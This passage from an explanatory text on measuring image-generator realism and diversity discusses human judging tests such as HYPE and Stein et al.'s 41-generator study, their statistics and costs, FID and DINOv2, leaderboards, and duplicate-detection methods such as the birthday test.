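If a test finds no significant difference from 50%, the images may be indistinguishable from photographs, or the test may have been too small. If people's true accuracy is 54% and a team collects only 100 independent judgements, the result will be significant about one time in five. The other four times, the team could wrongly conclude that people can't tell the difference, and a smaller test would make that error more likely.

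An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest departure from 50% that would be too small to matter. The images count as equivalent to photographs only if the results rule out anything larger, in either direction. Accuracy well below 50% also means that people see a difference, even if they misread it. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for accuracy must lie entirely within the margin. (It is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

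If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, the number of independent judgements needed for 80% power is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2 \times 0.25}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{2.14}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the margin. A margin of 5 points takes about 860 judgements and a margin of 2 points about 5,350, before multiplying by the design effect. No finite number can prove that accuracy is exactly 50%.

If the 2,000 votes on the generated digits were independent, the 90% interval for accuracy would run from 50.6% to 54.2%. Accuracy would then be significantly above chance but also equivalent to chance within 5 points, because the advantage would be real but small. With a design effect of 2, the upper end reaches 55.0%, and the result narrowly fails the equivalence test.

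StyleGAN's small faces do better, with judges right 49.3% of the time (standard error 1.3 points, 90% interval 47.2% to 51.4%). That makes their accuracy equivalent to the 50% expected from guessing within a margin of 3 points, but not 2. Nobody set a margin beforehand, so the 3 points only describe how precise the result was.

Careless judges make any generator pass an equivalence test, because someone who answers at random, or calls every picture real, is right half the time. So a team must also show that its judges could have spotted a difference. HYPE's entry test partly shows this, and mixing in a few obviously bad fakes would too. The margin should apply to sensitivity as well as average accuracy, since a strong leaning towards either answer pulls accuracy towards 50%.

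### What it costs

HYPE-infinity costs $60 because it pays thirty judges $12 an hour for ten minutes each. HYPE-time takes each judge about an hour, so it costs about $360. Zhou and colleagues tested another 60 judges to see how the number of judges affects precision, and concluded that the confidence interval begins to converge at around 30. The interval shrinks more slowly after that, but no particular number of judges is an obvious place to stop, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judges. Halving the interval always takes four times as many judges and costs four times as much.

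| Judges | 95% interval | Judges' pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ± 8.1 points | $20 |
| 30 | ± 4.7 | $60 |
| 120 | ± 2.4 | $240 |
| 480 | ± 1.2 | $960 |

Judges earn two cents per correct answer, so their pay falls as generators improve. Only a judge who gets every picture right earns $12 an hour. The average judge would have earned $8.70 an hour on StyleGAN's large faces ($1.45 in ten minutes) and about $5.90 an hour on the small ones.

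The $60 also seems to exclude the entry test, for which workers are paid $1 even if they fail. If half the workers failed (the true share is unknown), finding thirty judges would require sixty entry tests. Zhou and colleagues planned to spread this cost by having the same qualified workers judge many generators.

Amazon Mechanical Turk also charges a fee. Its *Pricing* page lists 20% of all pay, plus 20% of the basic reward for tasks with ten or more assignments. With these fees, the $60 in bonuses would cost $72 and sixty entry tests would cost $84, for a total of $156.

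Researchers can no longer run the test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *FAQs* (2026). Prolific, the other platform mentioned above, has stricter rules on pay. Researchers must pay participants at least $8 an hour and should pay $12, according to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*. Prolific also charges a fee on all pay, including bonuses, of a third for universities and non-profits and about 43% for companies.

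HYPE's pay scheme would break these rules, because Prolific doesn't count bonuses towards the minimum. A researcher would have to pay a fixed amount for the ten minutes, plus the two cents per correct answer. Prolific requires a payment of at least $0.14 to people who fail a screening question, but that is very little for a ten-minute entry test. It is fairer to run the entry test as a separate study at the normal rate. The table assumes that half the people pass, both parts take ten minutes, and judges are right as often as they were on StyleGAN's large faces.

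| | Pay | Total, university | Total, company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 judges at $12 an hour | $60 | $80 | $86 |
| 60 entry tests at $12 an hour | $120 | $160 | $171 |
| Bonuses for correct answers | $43 | $58 | $62 |
| Sum | $223 | $298 | $319 |

The $60 test now costs about $300 the first time, before any tax on the fee, and most of the increase comes from finding qualified judges. That recruiting cost weakens the case for using many judges with few pictures each, but this design can still cost less. For a university, 60 judges with 50 pictures each would cost about $460 and bring the standard error down to 1.8 points. Reaching the same precision with 100 pictures each would take 54 judges and cost about $540.

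HYPE-time would cost a university $480 at $12 an hour, without entry tests or bonuses. That rate may be too low for an hour's work. Prolific cites research suggesting about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 an hour for half-hour studies, because lower pay attracts a narrower range of people.

Better generators may also raise the price of a test by making people look longer at each picture. Prolific checks the hourly rate against the median time participants take, not the researcher's estimate. A ten-minute test with a hundred pictures allows six seconds for each. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, people needed more than ten seconds on average to do noticeably better than chance. At ten seconds per picture, the test takes nearly 17 minutes, and thirty judges cost $100 in basic pay instead of $60.

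## Stein et al., 2023: forty-one generators and a thousand paid judges

HYPE's creators tested only GANs. By 2023 the main rivals to GANs were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Researchers didn't know whether FID scored the two kinds fairly. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, by George Stein and colleagues at the company Layer 6 AI, compared both kinds in what they believed was the largest human test of image generators at the time. They collected about 207,000 answers from 1,036 paid participants on 41 generators.

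### How the test worked

The 41 generators were trained on four image collections: 13 on CIFAR-10 thumbnails, 11 on ImageNet pictures, 9 on FFHQ faces and 8 on LSUN bedrooms. All the images except the thumbnails were 256 pixels square. At least 25 people judged each generator, and nobody judged more than one.

Each participant learned at the start that exactly half the pictures were real. They practised on 40 pictures and then judged 200 more, 100 real and 100 generated, one at a time and without a time limit. The correct answer appeared after every response in both practice and test. The paper calls the task two-alternative forced choice, but it is a single-image test. The design follows HYPE-infinity, with several changes.

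| | HYPE-infinity | Stein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges per generator | 30 | at least 25 |
| Test pictures per judge | 100 | 200 |
| Pool of pictures, real and generated | 5,000 each | 2,000 each |
| Preparation | entry test with a 65% pass mark | 40 practice pictures |
| Platform | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| Pay | $1 for the entry test, $0.02 per correct answer | £1.80, plus £0.001 per correct answer |

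Stein and colleagues dropped the entry test because it mixed pictures from all the generators under study, so a generator added later would be rated by judges who had passed a different test. They relied on practice instead, citing research that training improves crowd workers' data more reliably than screening workers by reputation. Participants only had to be fluent in English and have finished college.

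Salimans and colleagues had found that feedback changed their results drastically. Stein et al. gave feedback deliberately because they wanted to measure the best accuracy people could reach. In preliminary experiments, error rates did not differ significantly between the first and second halves of the test, which suggests that most of the learning happened during practice.

The pay gave people little reason to look closely. Over 200 pictures, a perfect judge would earn a bonus of 20p and a guesser about 10p, whereas HYPE paid a perfect judge a dollar more than a guesser. Participants spent 199 to 429 seconds on the test pictures, depending on the generator. That is one to two seconds per picture, far less than the ten seconds or more that people needed in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*. The judges might well have caught more fakes if they had been paid to take their time.

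The judges were also young. Of the 897 who released their details, 64% were under 30. The paper reports no significant difference between demographic groups, but its figures suggest one. The 46 people aged 50 or over made about half a standard deviation more mistakes than others on the same task, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy fell much more steeply with age, from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties. An older crowd would probably have given all 41 generators higher scores.

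The median standard error across the 41 tests was 1.5 percentage points. Two generators therefore had to differ by about 6 points for the test to detect the difference reliably, compared with 8 to 10 points for HYPE. As with HYPE, extra judges would have helped more than extra pictures. For DiT, an ImageNet generator, the standard error was 1.6 points with 25 judges and 200 pictures each, and 50 judges with 100 pictures each would have reduced it to about 1.2.

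The typical participant earned about £1.90 for 15 minutes. That comes to roughly £48 per generator and £2,000 for the whole experiment, before Prolific's fee.

### Which generators fooled people

Diffusion models had the highest error rates on three of the four collections. The table gives the average error rate for each main type, with the number of generators in brackets.

| Pictures | Diffusion | GANs | Transformers |
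|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.4% (3) | 29.7% (8) | |
| ImageNet | 28.5% (6) | 17.4% (3) | 20.3% (2) |
| LSUN bedrooms | 31.7% (3) | 16.9% (3) | 20.9% (1) |
| FFHQ faces | 18.6% (1) | 20.5% (6) | 17.3% (1) |

(Transformers here are networks that build a picture out of a sequence of small pieces, much as a language model builds a text.)

These averages depend on which generators the team included. The GANs on CIFAR-10 include old ones such as WGAN-GP, which scored 17.0%. The best GAN, StyleGAN-XL, scored 39.9%, level with the weakest diffusion model. Diffusion's advantage is more convincing on ImageNet and bedrooms, where the weakest diffusion model beat the best GAN by 3.6 and 5.0 points. The face results are weak evidence about diffusion because the only diffusion model tested was LDM, and its pictures had an FID of 8.1 instead of the published 5.0. Stein and colleagues asked LDM's creators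 about the discrepancy but got no reply.

No generator reached the 50% error rate expected from guessing. LSGM-ODE, a diffusion model for CIFAR-10 thumbnails, came closest at 43.7%, or a d′ of about 0.3. The highest error rates on larger pictures were 38.7% for bedrooms, 33.0% for ImageNet and 29.9% for faces. Response bias hardly affected these results, since participants answered "real" between 47% and 55% of the time for every generator.

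The test sorts generators into good, middling and poor, but leaves the order within each group uncertain. On ImageNet, 37 of the 55 possible pairs differ significantly by the published standard errors, before any correction for multiple comparisons, but no generator differs significantly from the next one in the ranking. The paper's claim that the test separated the vast majority of the models is therefore generous.

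### Real photographs or rival generators as the yardstick

Stein and colleagues argue for absolute testing, which compares each generator's images only with real photographs. The alternative is to show people images from two generators and ask which are better. An absolute score doesn't depend on which other generators were in the experiment, so a team can add a new generator later by running one more test. A score of 50% always means that people can't tell the generated images from photographs.

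They also argue from cost. The number of absolute tests grows in proportion to the number of generators, but the number of possible pairs grows with its square. Comparing every pair within the four collections would have taken 197 experiments instead of 41. Nobody needs to test every pair, however. Ranking systems such as Elo, which comes from chess, give each competitor a rating R and assume that A beats B with probability

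$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A new generator then needs only enough comparisons with some of the others to fix its own rating.

Direct comparison also needs far fewer judgements to detect a small difference, which matters most when both generators are nearly perfect. Suppose d′ between photographs and generated pictures is 0.3 for generator A and 0.1 for generator B. In single-image tests, neutral judges would misclassify 44% of pictures in the test of A and 48% in the test of B. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 4,900 independent judgements. If judges instead saw one picture from each generator and chose the more realistic, they would choose B 55.6% of the time, and about 620 judgements would be enough. Every judge would also see pictures from both generators, so differences in skill between judges would mostly cancel out.

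The drawback is that the result no longer shows how far either generator's images are from real photographs. Xu and colleagues avoided this in their test of textures by entering two sets of real photographs as competitors, which seems to combine the advantages of both designs.

Public leaderboards mostly leave out real photographs. On Arena, formerly LMArena, a visitor types a description, sees pictures from two unnamed generators and votes for the one they prefer. In December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) listed 37 models and 3.8 million votes. By 29 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 88 models, with 953,510 votes behind its ranking for art. Developers now announce their rankings as news. Microsoft titled an announcement in August *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) and reported a gain of 79 Elo points over the previous version, which means people would prefer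 the new one about 61% of the time. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), leading developers also run smaller paired tests of their own, with controls that a public site can't enforce.

Even with a million votes, the top of such a ranking is uncertain. The first two models in Arena's art ranking were 4 points apart, so visitors would prefer the leader to the runner-up 50.6% of the time. Detecting a preference that slight with 80% power would take about 60,000 votes comparing just those two models.

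Preferring an image is also different from judging it realistic. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett had 47 people rank faces in sets of four. Participants believed all the faces were computer-generated, but half were real photographs. Afterwards they rated how attractive each face was. The team then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard comparing unattractive real faces with attractive generated ones. The generated faces led by 124 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. Asking people to judge only image quality reduced the gap only to 117 points. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by just 12 points, though the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller (10 points on a 100-point scale, against 34).

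A developer can also influence the outcome of an open leaderboard. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that a developer could raise a language model's rank by voting strategically, submitting prompts that suit the model, or entering irrelevant extra models. Their conclusions apply to any ranking that uses the same statistics and is open to outside votes, prompts or entries. Entering extra models works only because each model's rating depends on the other competitors, and absolute testing avoids this dependence.

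### FID against the judges

Stein and colleagues had scores for 41 generators, so they could check FID far more thoroughly than was possible with HYPE's six results. They also computed the same distance with other networks in place of Inception. They recommend DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without labels. The table gives correlations with the human error rate, calculated from the published scores. As in the HYPE comparison, −1 would be perfect agreement.

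| Pictures | Generators | FID (Inception) | Same distance with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | −0.96 | −0.98 |
| ImageNet | 11 | +0.37 | −0.77 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 8 | −0.13 | −0.92 |
| FFHQ faces | 9 | −0.60 | −0.45 |

FID tracks the judges' error rate well on CIFAR-10, even among the eight generators with an FID below 5 (correlation −0.87). On ImageNet the correlation has the wrong sign, but that is due to one unusual entry, a version of DiT with a setting that makes pictures more typical of their category and less varied. It had the worst FID of the eleven generators, 17.2, and the highest error rate, 33.0%. FID is supposed to penalise a lack of variety, so this disagreement with the judges isn't a fault. Without that entry the correlation is −0.03, so FID still didn't predict which generators' pictures looked real. StyleGAN-XL and the ordinary version of DiT had almost the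 same FID, 2.9 and 2.8, but error rates of 15.3% and 28.6%.

Noise in the human scores can't explain such a poor match. Given the standard errors on ImageNet, an automatic score that ranked realism perfectly would still have reached a correlation of about 0.97 in absolute value.

The likelier explanation is that Inception learned features for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories of object, few of which have anything to do with faces or the layout of a room. Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the distance. In pictures of faces, Inception typically responded to things outside the face, and in pictures of bedrooms, to a single object. DINOv2 usually responded to the whole structure of the picture.

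For faces, DINOv2's correlation with human scores is no better than FID's, and neither is statistically significant. Without one very poor generator, FID's correlation there weakens from −0.60 to −0.24, and DINOv2's weakens to −0.33. The team compared nine networks against the same human scores before recommending DINOv2, so its correlations are probably slightly inflated, but the improvement on ImageNet and bedrooms is too large to be explained by that. Processing 50,000 pictures with DINOv2 took only about 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

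The team checked whether people mistook unusual real pictures for fakes, which would penalise generators with varied output. They found no such tendency for ImageNet or faces and a slight one for bedrooms. Some of the "real" bedrooms were computer renderings, which people had understandably called fake. The tendency disappeared after the team removed the 6% of bedroom pictures that people most often called fake.

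### Programs that judge single pictures

FID and its DINOv2 version score a whole set of pictures at once. Kolchinski and colleagues wanted a program that could replace the human judge in a single-image test. They collected HYPE labels for 4,803 small images of faces from ProGAN and StyleGAN. The program measured the distance from each face's features to the nearest features in a reference set, at seven levels of the Inception network. It then combined the seven distances to predict whether a person would call the face real.

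The program predicted 66.4% of labels correctly on StyleGAN faces and 65.0% on ProGAN faces. The paper describes this as matching the rate at which people agree with each other, which was 58.9% for StyleGAN and 65.5% for ProGAN. But people called 62.2% of the StyleGAN faces real, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored 62.2%, which is also above human agreement. With 310 faces in the test set, the 4-point improvement over that score could be due to chance. The ProGAN result is much better evidence, because people's labels were split almost evenly and always giving the same answer would have scored only 51%.

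Kolchinski's team also had five people judge each of another 400 faces, and compared the program's score for each face with the share of judges who called it real. The rank correlation was about 0.45 for ProGAN and 0.31 for StyleGAN, so the program was less useful for StyleGAN, the better generator, where a substitute for human judges would help most.

Later programs are trained on people's preferences instead, and they have the same biases. Mannering and colleagues edited photographs of faces one attribute at a time and scored the results with five such programs. Of 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five programs. In one example, four programs gave an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) a higher score than an unattractive one from GPT-Image-2 (2026), although the older model's picture had visible flaws.

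Vision-language models can judge pictures without special training. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), the best models agreed with human annotators on about 85% of yes/no decisions, but those decisions were about whether a picture followed its instructions. Models do worse on the details that reveal a fake. The model judge in *ImagenWorld* (2026) matched human ratings of relevance and general appearance about as well as people matched each other, but it was too lenient about unreadable text and glitches at the edges of objects. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) also found that models were close to people on overall ratings but much worse at noticing wrong anatomy. Agreement on overall quality is therefore poor evidence that a model can replace people in a test of realism.

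The experiment by Kim and colleagues is the closest to a real-or-generated test with models as judges. People found portraits by ChatGPT-4o harder to detect than those by Imagen 3 (80.4% against 88.9% correct), and so did 15 of the 19 models. The gap was 8.5 points for people, but 27 for Grok 4.3 and 4.5 for Kimi K3. This is encouraging but weak evidence that models could rank generators as people do, because the experiment compared only two generators.

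The models' answers were also unstable. Each model saw four labelled example portraits before the test, and the team repeated the test with different examples. Over six runs, the models changed their answer at least once on an average of about one portrait in four. GPT-5.4's accuracy ranged from 64% to 82%, a wider spread than the differences between generators that a test usually has to detect. Claude Fable 5 was the steadiest, changing its answer on 11% of portraits.

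But Claude Fable 5 also caught every generated portrait from both generators, so its answers couldn't show that one generator was harder for people. Models become less useful as substitutes for people as they surpass them at detecting generated images, unless somebody can limit a model to what a person would notice. Telling a model to answer as a person would doesn't seem to work. In a small trial, Kim's team told four models to answer as a typical participant in their twenties or in their sixties. The models' accuracy changed by less than 4 points, whereas the real participants' accuracy differed by more than 22.

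## What judging single images cannot show

A program that stores a million photographs and returns one at random would pass every test described so far. Its pictures are real photographs, so even skilled judges with unlimited time could only guess. Theis and colleagues used such a lookup table to show that convincing pictures don't prove that a model has learned what images in general look like. The program fails when scored by likelihood, the probability a model assigns to real images, because it assigns zero probability to any photograph it hasn't stored.

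A judge can assess the realism of a single picture because flaws such as a malformed hand are visible in it. Variety, missing categories and copying depend on the generator's other pictures or on its training collection, which a judge looking at one picture doesn't see.

Suppose real photographs fall into a thousand equally common kinds, and a generator makes flawless pictures of only five hundred of them. A judge who doesn't know this has to guess and is wrong half the time. A judge who knows which kinds are missing would answer "real" for those and "generated" for everything else. That judge would catch every generated picture and misjudge only the photographs of kinds the generator can make. If half the images are real, the error rate would be 25%.

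Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) make the same argument about generated text in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. People have a good idea of what human writing looks like, but they don't know what a model is unable to write. A person who judges one sentence at a time would therefore give the same score to a perfect model and to one that only ever returns a single good sentence.

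### Trading variety for realism

Many generators have a setting that makes their pictures more typical and less varied. In StyleGAN, the setting is truncation. The network first turns random numbers into a list of numbers, w, that determines the face. The average of w over many draws, w̄, corresponds to a sort of average face, and truncation moves every face towards it:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

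Truncation with ψ = 1 changes nothing, and with ψ = 0 it makes every picture show the average face. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, explains why truncation helps. The training photographs include few unusual faces, so the network probably learns to draw them badly, and truncation avoids them.

Zhou and colleagues set ψ to 0.7, which brought each face 30% closer to the average. Judges' error rate rose from 19.0% to 27.6%, while FID worsened from 4.4 to 13.8. Both measures can be right, because the judges saw fewer botched faces but could not tell from single images that unusual faces of every kind had become rarer. FID reflects this loss of variety because it compares whole sets of images.

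*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) measures realism and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated pictures that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that lie close to generated ones. When StyleGAN was truncated until it produced only the average face, precision was high and recall was zero.

FID reflects realism as well as variety, so it doesn't always penalise truncation. According to *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN, mild truncation improved FID moderately, but stronger truncation made it much worse. In *Self-Distilled StyleGAN* (2022), however, FID worsened with each step of truncation.

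Truncation can also reduce variety without improving realism. It did not significantly change BigGAN's HYPE scores, but it worsened FID on four of the five subjects, all except French horns.

Diffusion models have a similar setting, called guidance, which pushes each picture towards the category the user asked for. In the experiment by Stein and colleagues, switching from weak to strong guidance raised DiT's error rate from 28.6% to 33.0%, a gap of about two standard errors. To see what this did to variety, they used the Vendi score,

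$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the λ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between all the pictures, divided by the number of pictures. The result is an effective number of different pictures. A hundred identical pictures score 1, and a hundred with nothing in common score 100.

| Vendi score | Real photographs | DiT, weak guidance | DiT, strong guidance |
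|---|---|---|---|
| Within a category, DINOv2 features | 15.9 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Within a category, Inception features | 6.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| All categories together, Inception features | 89 | 89 | 130 |

Strong guidance removed more than half of the variety within a category, as measured with DINOv2's features. Automatic scores can easily mislead, though. In the last row, which covers all categories together, the strongly guided pictures score as more varied than real photographs when measured with Inception's features. This is presumably because guidance makes the categories more distinct from each other while making the pictures within each one more alike. Stein and colleagues therefore relied on the scores within categories.

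They also found that lack of variety could not explain why FID and the judges disagreed about other generators. GigaGAN, for instance, had a better FID than most of the diffusion models, although its variety was further from that of real photographs and its pictures fooled fewer people.

Developers may have been making the same trade-off from one model to the next. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (2024) concludes that progress in open models had favoured realism and faithfulness to the written description over diversity. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) measured how much pictures generated from one description varied in the respect a user had asked about, on a scale from 0 (no variation) to 1. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.21, the Large version 0.20 and Qwen-Image 0.12. On an automatic score that estimates how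 much people like single pictures, the same models scored 7.6, 8.9 and 11.6. The models that scored higher on liking therefore produced less varied pictures, though three models are too few to prove a trend.

### What a judge of fifty pictures could notice

A HYPE judge sees 50 generated pictures in one sitting, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that their score may reflect diversity to some extent, since people can notice similarities across pictures. The most obvious sign of a narrow range would be the same picture turning up twice. Fifty pictures form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, each pair matches with probability 1/N, and the chance of at least one repeat is about

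$$1 - e^{-1225/N}$$

The judges of Stein and colleagues each saw 100 generated pictures, which form 4,950 pairs.

| Different pictures the generator can make | Chance of a repeat among 50 | Among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 22% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Even if a generator could produce only 5,000 pictures, a HYPE judge would usually not notice. If a picture did repeat, the judge would have to remember it among dozens of others. Recognizing it would help with only one answer, the one for its second appearance, and a guessing judge would get that answer right half the time anyway. Perfect memory would therefore lower a guessing judge's average error rate only from 50% to about 49.9%.

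Thirty judges together see about 1,300 different draws from the generator, which form about 844,000 pairs. A generator that could make only 100,000 different pictures would produce about eight repeats among these draws. But the two copies would usually go to different judges, and nobody compares what different judges saw.

Missing kinds of image are harder to notice than repeated ones. If 2% of real photographs show someone in a hat, a perfect generator would still produce no hats in 36% of batches of fifty. A person would have to be looking for hats, and would have to see about 150 pictures without one before the absence was significant at the 5% level.

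### The birthday test

In a room of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 366 possible dates. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used this fact to test how varied a generator's images are. A program picks out the 20 or so most similar pairs from a batch of generated pictures, and a person decides whether any are duplicates. The researchers repeat this with new batches to find the batch size at which half of them contain a duplicate.

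The chance of a duplicate is about 1 − exp(−s²/2N), which reaches one half when

$$N = \frac{s^2}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72\,s^2$$

Arora and Zhang round this up to s². A batch of 400 contains 79,800 pairs, too many for a person to check, but checking a shortlist of 20 takes a minute or two. The program that picks the shortlist can judge similarity crudely as long as it includes the true duplicates. Any it misses make the generator's range look larger than it is.

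For faces, they trained three GANs on the roughly 200,000 photographs in CelebA. Two of them, DCGAN and a variant, produced duplicates in at least half of batches of about 400. Their range was therefore at most about 160,000 faces by the rounded rule, or 115,000 by the exact formula, which is smaller than the training set. The third, ALI, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often. This puts its range between 700,000 and a million faces, several times the size of the training set but still small compared with the variety of human faces.

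On CIFAR-10 they tested Stacked GAN, the best generator for that collection at the time, one category at a time. Repeated images appeared in batches of 50 for automobiles and frogs, 100 for cats and trucks, and 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. By the exact formula, the generator could make about 1,800 different automobiles. A single-image test on CIFAR-10 would be unlikely to reveal this, because fifty pictures spread over ten categories include about five automobiles, with about a half-percent chance of a repeat among them.

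Arora and Zhang found that the duplicates clearly differed from the nearest training images, so they weren't copies. A generator can therefore pass a check for copying and still produce a narrow range of images.

The formula assumes that all outputs are equally likely, as Borji points out. If a generator made one picture 10% of the time and never repeated itself otherwise, it would often produce a duplicate among 20 pictures despite an enormous range. Arora and Zhang reply that such lopsidedness is itself a fault. More generally, if a share ρ of the output falls on N pictures, about ρs of the draws come from those pictures, and the chance of a duplicate is at least about 1 − exp(−ρ²s²/2N). (Their printed theorem has ρ where it should have ρ², which matters little when ρ is close to 1.)

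The check for duplicates also requires sharp pictures. People couldn't decide whether two blurry faces from a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generator, were the same. With generated bedrooms, the program mostly picked out ruined pictures that shared one noise pattern (43 out of 900 had it), and the most similar of the remaining pairs didn't look alike. Running the same check on real photographs would show how often people mistake lookalikes for duplicates.

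A later version of the test, in *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018), used a face-recognition network instead of a person to decide whether two generated faces matched. The paper estimated the generator's range at about 60,000 faces, three times the size of the training set. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because a network built to recognise people may count two different pictures of the same person as a match.

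### Adding the model's own probabilities

One of the reviewers of the paper by Zhou and colleagues pointed them to HUSE, the method that Hashimoto and colleagues had developed for text. It supplies the information human judges lack, namely how likely the model was to produce each sentence. The ideal judge of whether a sentence y is human needs only two numbers, its probability in human writing and its probability under the model:

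$$P(\text{human} \mid y) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y) + p_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

A program can get the probability of a sentence under the model directly from the model. To estimate how common each sentence is in human writing, Hashimoto and colleagues had 20 Mechanical Turk workers rate how typical it was, from 1 to 5, and averaged the ratings. For Reddit comments, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the comment occurred.

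Each test uses 100 human sentences and 100 from the model. To predict whether a sentence is human, a simple classifier uses the 16 sentences with the most similar pairs of numbers. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so a score of 1 means that the classifier can't tell the model's sentences from human ones. The researchers also run the classifier on the ratings alone, and the difference between the two results measures what a human judge misses.

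They tried the models with ordinary sampling and at a lower "temperature", which favours likely words and so affects text roughly as truncation affects faces. The error rates below are half the published scores.

| Task | Error rate from ratings alone | With the model's probabilities added |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines, ordinary sampling | 29% | 27% |
| News headlines, low temperature | 46% | 13% |
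| Chat replies, ordinary sampling | 28% | 28% |
| Chat replies, low temperature | 46% | 25% |

Based on the ratings alone, lowering the temperature brought the headlines close to the 50% expected from guessing. But when the probabilities were included, the same change made the headlines much easier to tell from human ones. The low-temperature model almost never used unusual phrasing, so an unusual headline was probably written by a person. For example, in a story about a football team sacking its president, the real headline said the team had shaken up its "front office", and the model gave that wording almost no chance.

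HUSE would also detect the replay program. That program gives zero probability to anything it hasn't stored, so every new human sentence would be easy to tell apart from the program's output.

The method is hard to transfer to pictures, since nobody can directly compute the probability a GAN assigns to a given image. It is also unclear whether people could rate how common an image is. Short comments recur, so Hashimoto and colleagues could check the ratings against real frequencies, but photographs almost never recur exactly. HUSE also needs many ratings per sentence, with 4,000 in total for one test. Easily recognised models needed only about 10 workers per sentence, but the headlines needed more than 20.

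### Asking people to compare sets

The direct approach is to show people several pictures at once and ask how varied they are. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, found that people do this badly unless the question is specific. They built pairs of image sets with known answers. In some sets the subject varied but the attribute of interest did not. If the attribute were colour, for example, one set might show eight kinds of red fruit and the other eight apples of different colours. Annotators could pick the left or right set as more diverse, call the two equal, or say they couldn't tell.

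| Question | Correct, sets of 4 | Correct, sets of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30% | 27% |
| Which is more diverse in a named attribute? | 83% | 53% |
| The same, after counting the variants in each set | | 78% |

When no attribute was named, people did no better than guessing among the three real answers. This means that "diverse" has no single meaning, not that people can't see variety. Khanuja and colleagues found the same problem when they asked users what should vary in a picture of people at a table with laptops and books. One user wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted different activities, and a third wanted people of different ethnicities.

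Counting helped because it made annotators look at every picture. It also exposed a fault in the answer key, which listed one set of chairs as diverse. Everyone who looked at that set counted only three or four materials, because chairs that the designers had specified as metal, iron and aluminium looked the same.

Albuquerque and colleagues included the counting question when they compared five generators on 86 subjects, each paired with an attribute, such as apples and colour. They made 20 pictures per subject, combined them into sets of eight, and showed sets from two generators side by side. No generator was significantly more diverse than Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1, while Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 didn't significantly beat any other. A generator must win on at least 53 of the 86 subjects to be significantly ahead, so the test detects only large differences.

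Twenty annotators gave 24,591 answers, including pilots. At the reported average of 32 seconds each, that is about 220 hours of work. The Vendi score could replace some of this work. It matched the annotators' choice of set about 65% of the time, excluding ties, and about 80% of the time when the annotators' counts differed by more than four. It is therefore useful for spotting a generator that keeps making the same picture, but less useful for ranking two generators of similar variety.

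Stein and colleagues object to a related task, in which people compare two sets for realism, because a judge can decide from a single picture. If 5% of a generator's pictures had an obvious flaw (an invented figure), about a third of its sets of eight would contain at least one flawed picture, and those sets might lose even if the rest were good. Stein and colleagues limited their own human test to the realism of single pictures, because they thought realism was the only property people could judge correctly. They measured variety and copying by computation. The counting question partly meets their objection, since nobody can count the colours in a set from one picture. But eight pictures of apples are still too few to show whether the generator ever makes a rare kind of apple.

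### Finding copied pictures

Researchers often show generated pictures beside the most similar training pictures, so that readers can see they aren't copies. Theis and colleagues showed that a generator could pass this check by storing slightly shifted training photographs. They cut 28-by-28-pixel windows from CIFAR-10 photographs, shifted the windows slightly, and had a program find the nearest training picture by comparing pixels. A shift of two pixels, hardly visible to a person, could make the program return a different photograph.

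Stein and colleagues used a more careful measure. For each generated picture x, a program finds the nearest training picture t and computes

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\lVert x - t\rVert}{\text{average distance from } t \text{ to its } k \text{ nearest training pictures}}$$

The division matters because plain pictures are close to many others without being copies. A low value means that x is much closer to t than other training pictures are. The researchers searched 100,000 pictures from each of their 41 generators this way and looked at the matches.

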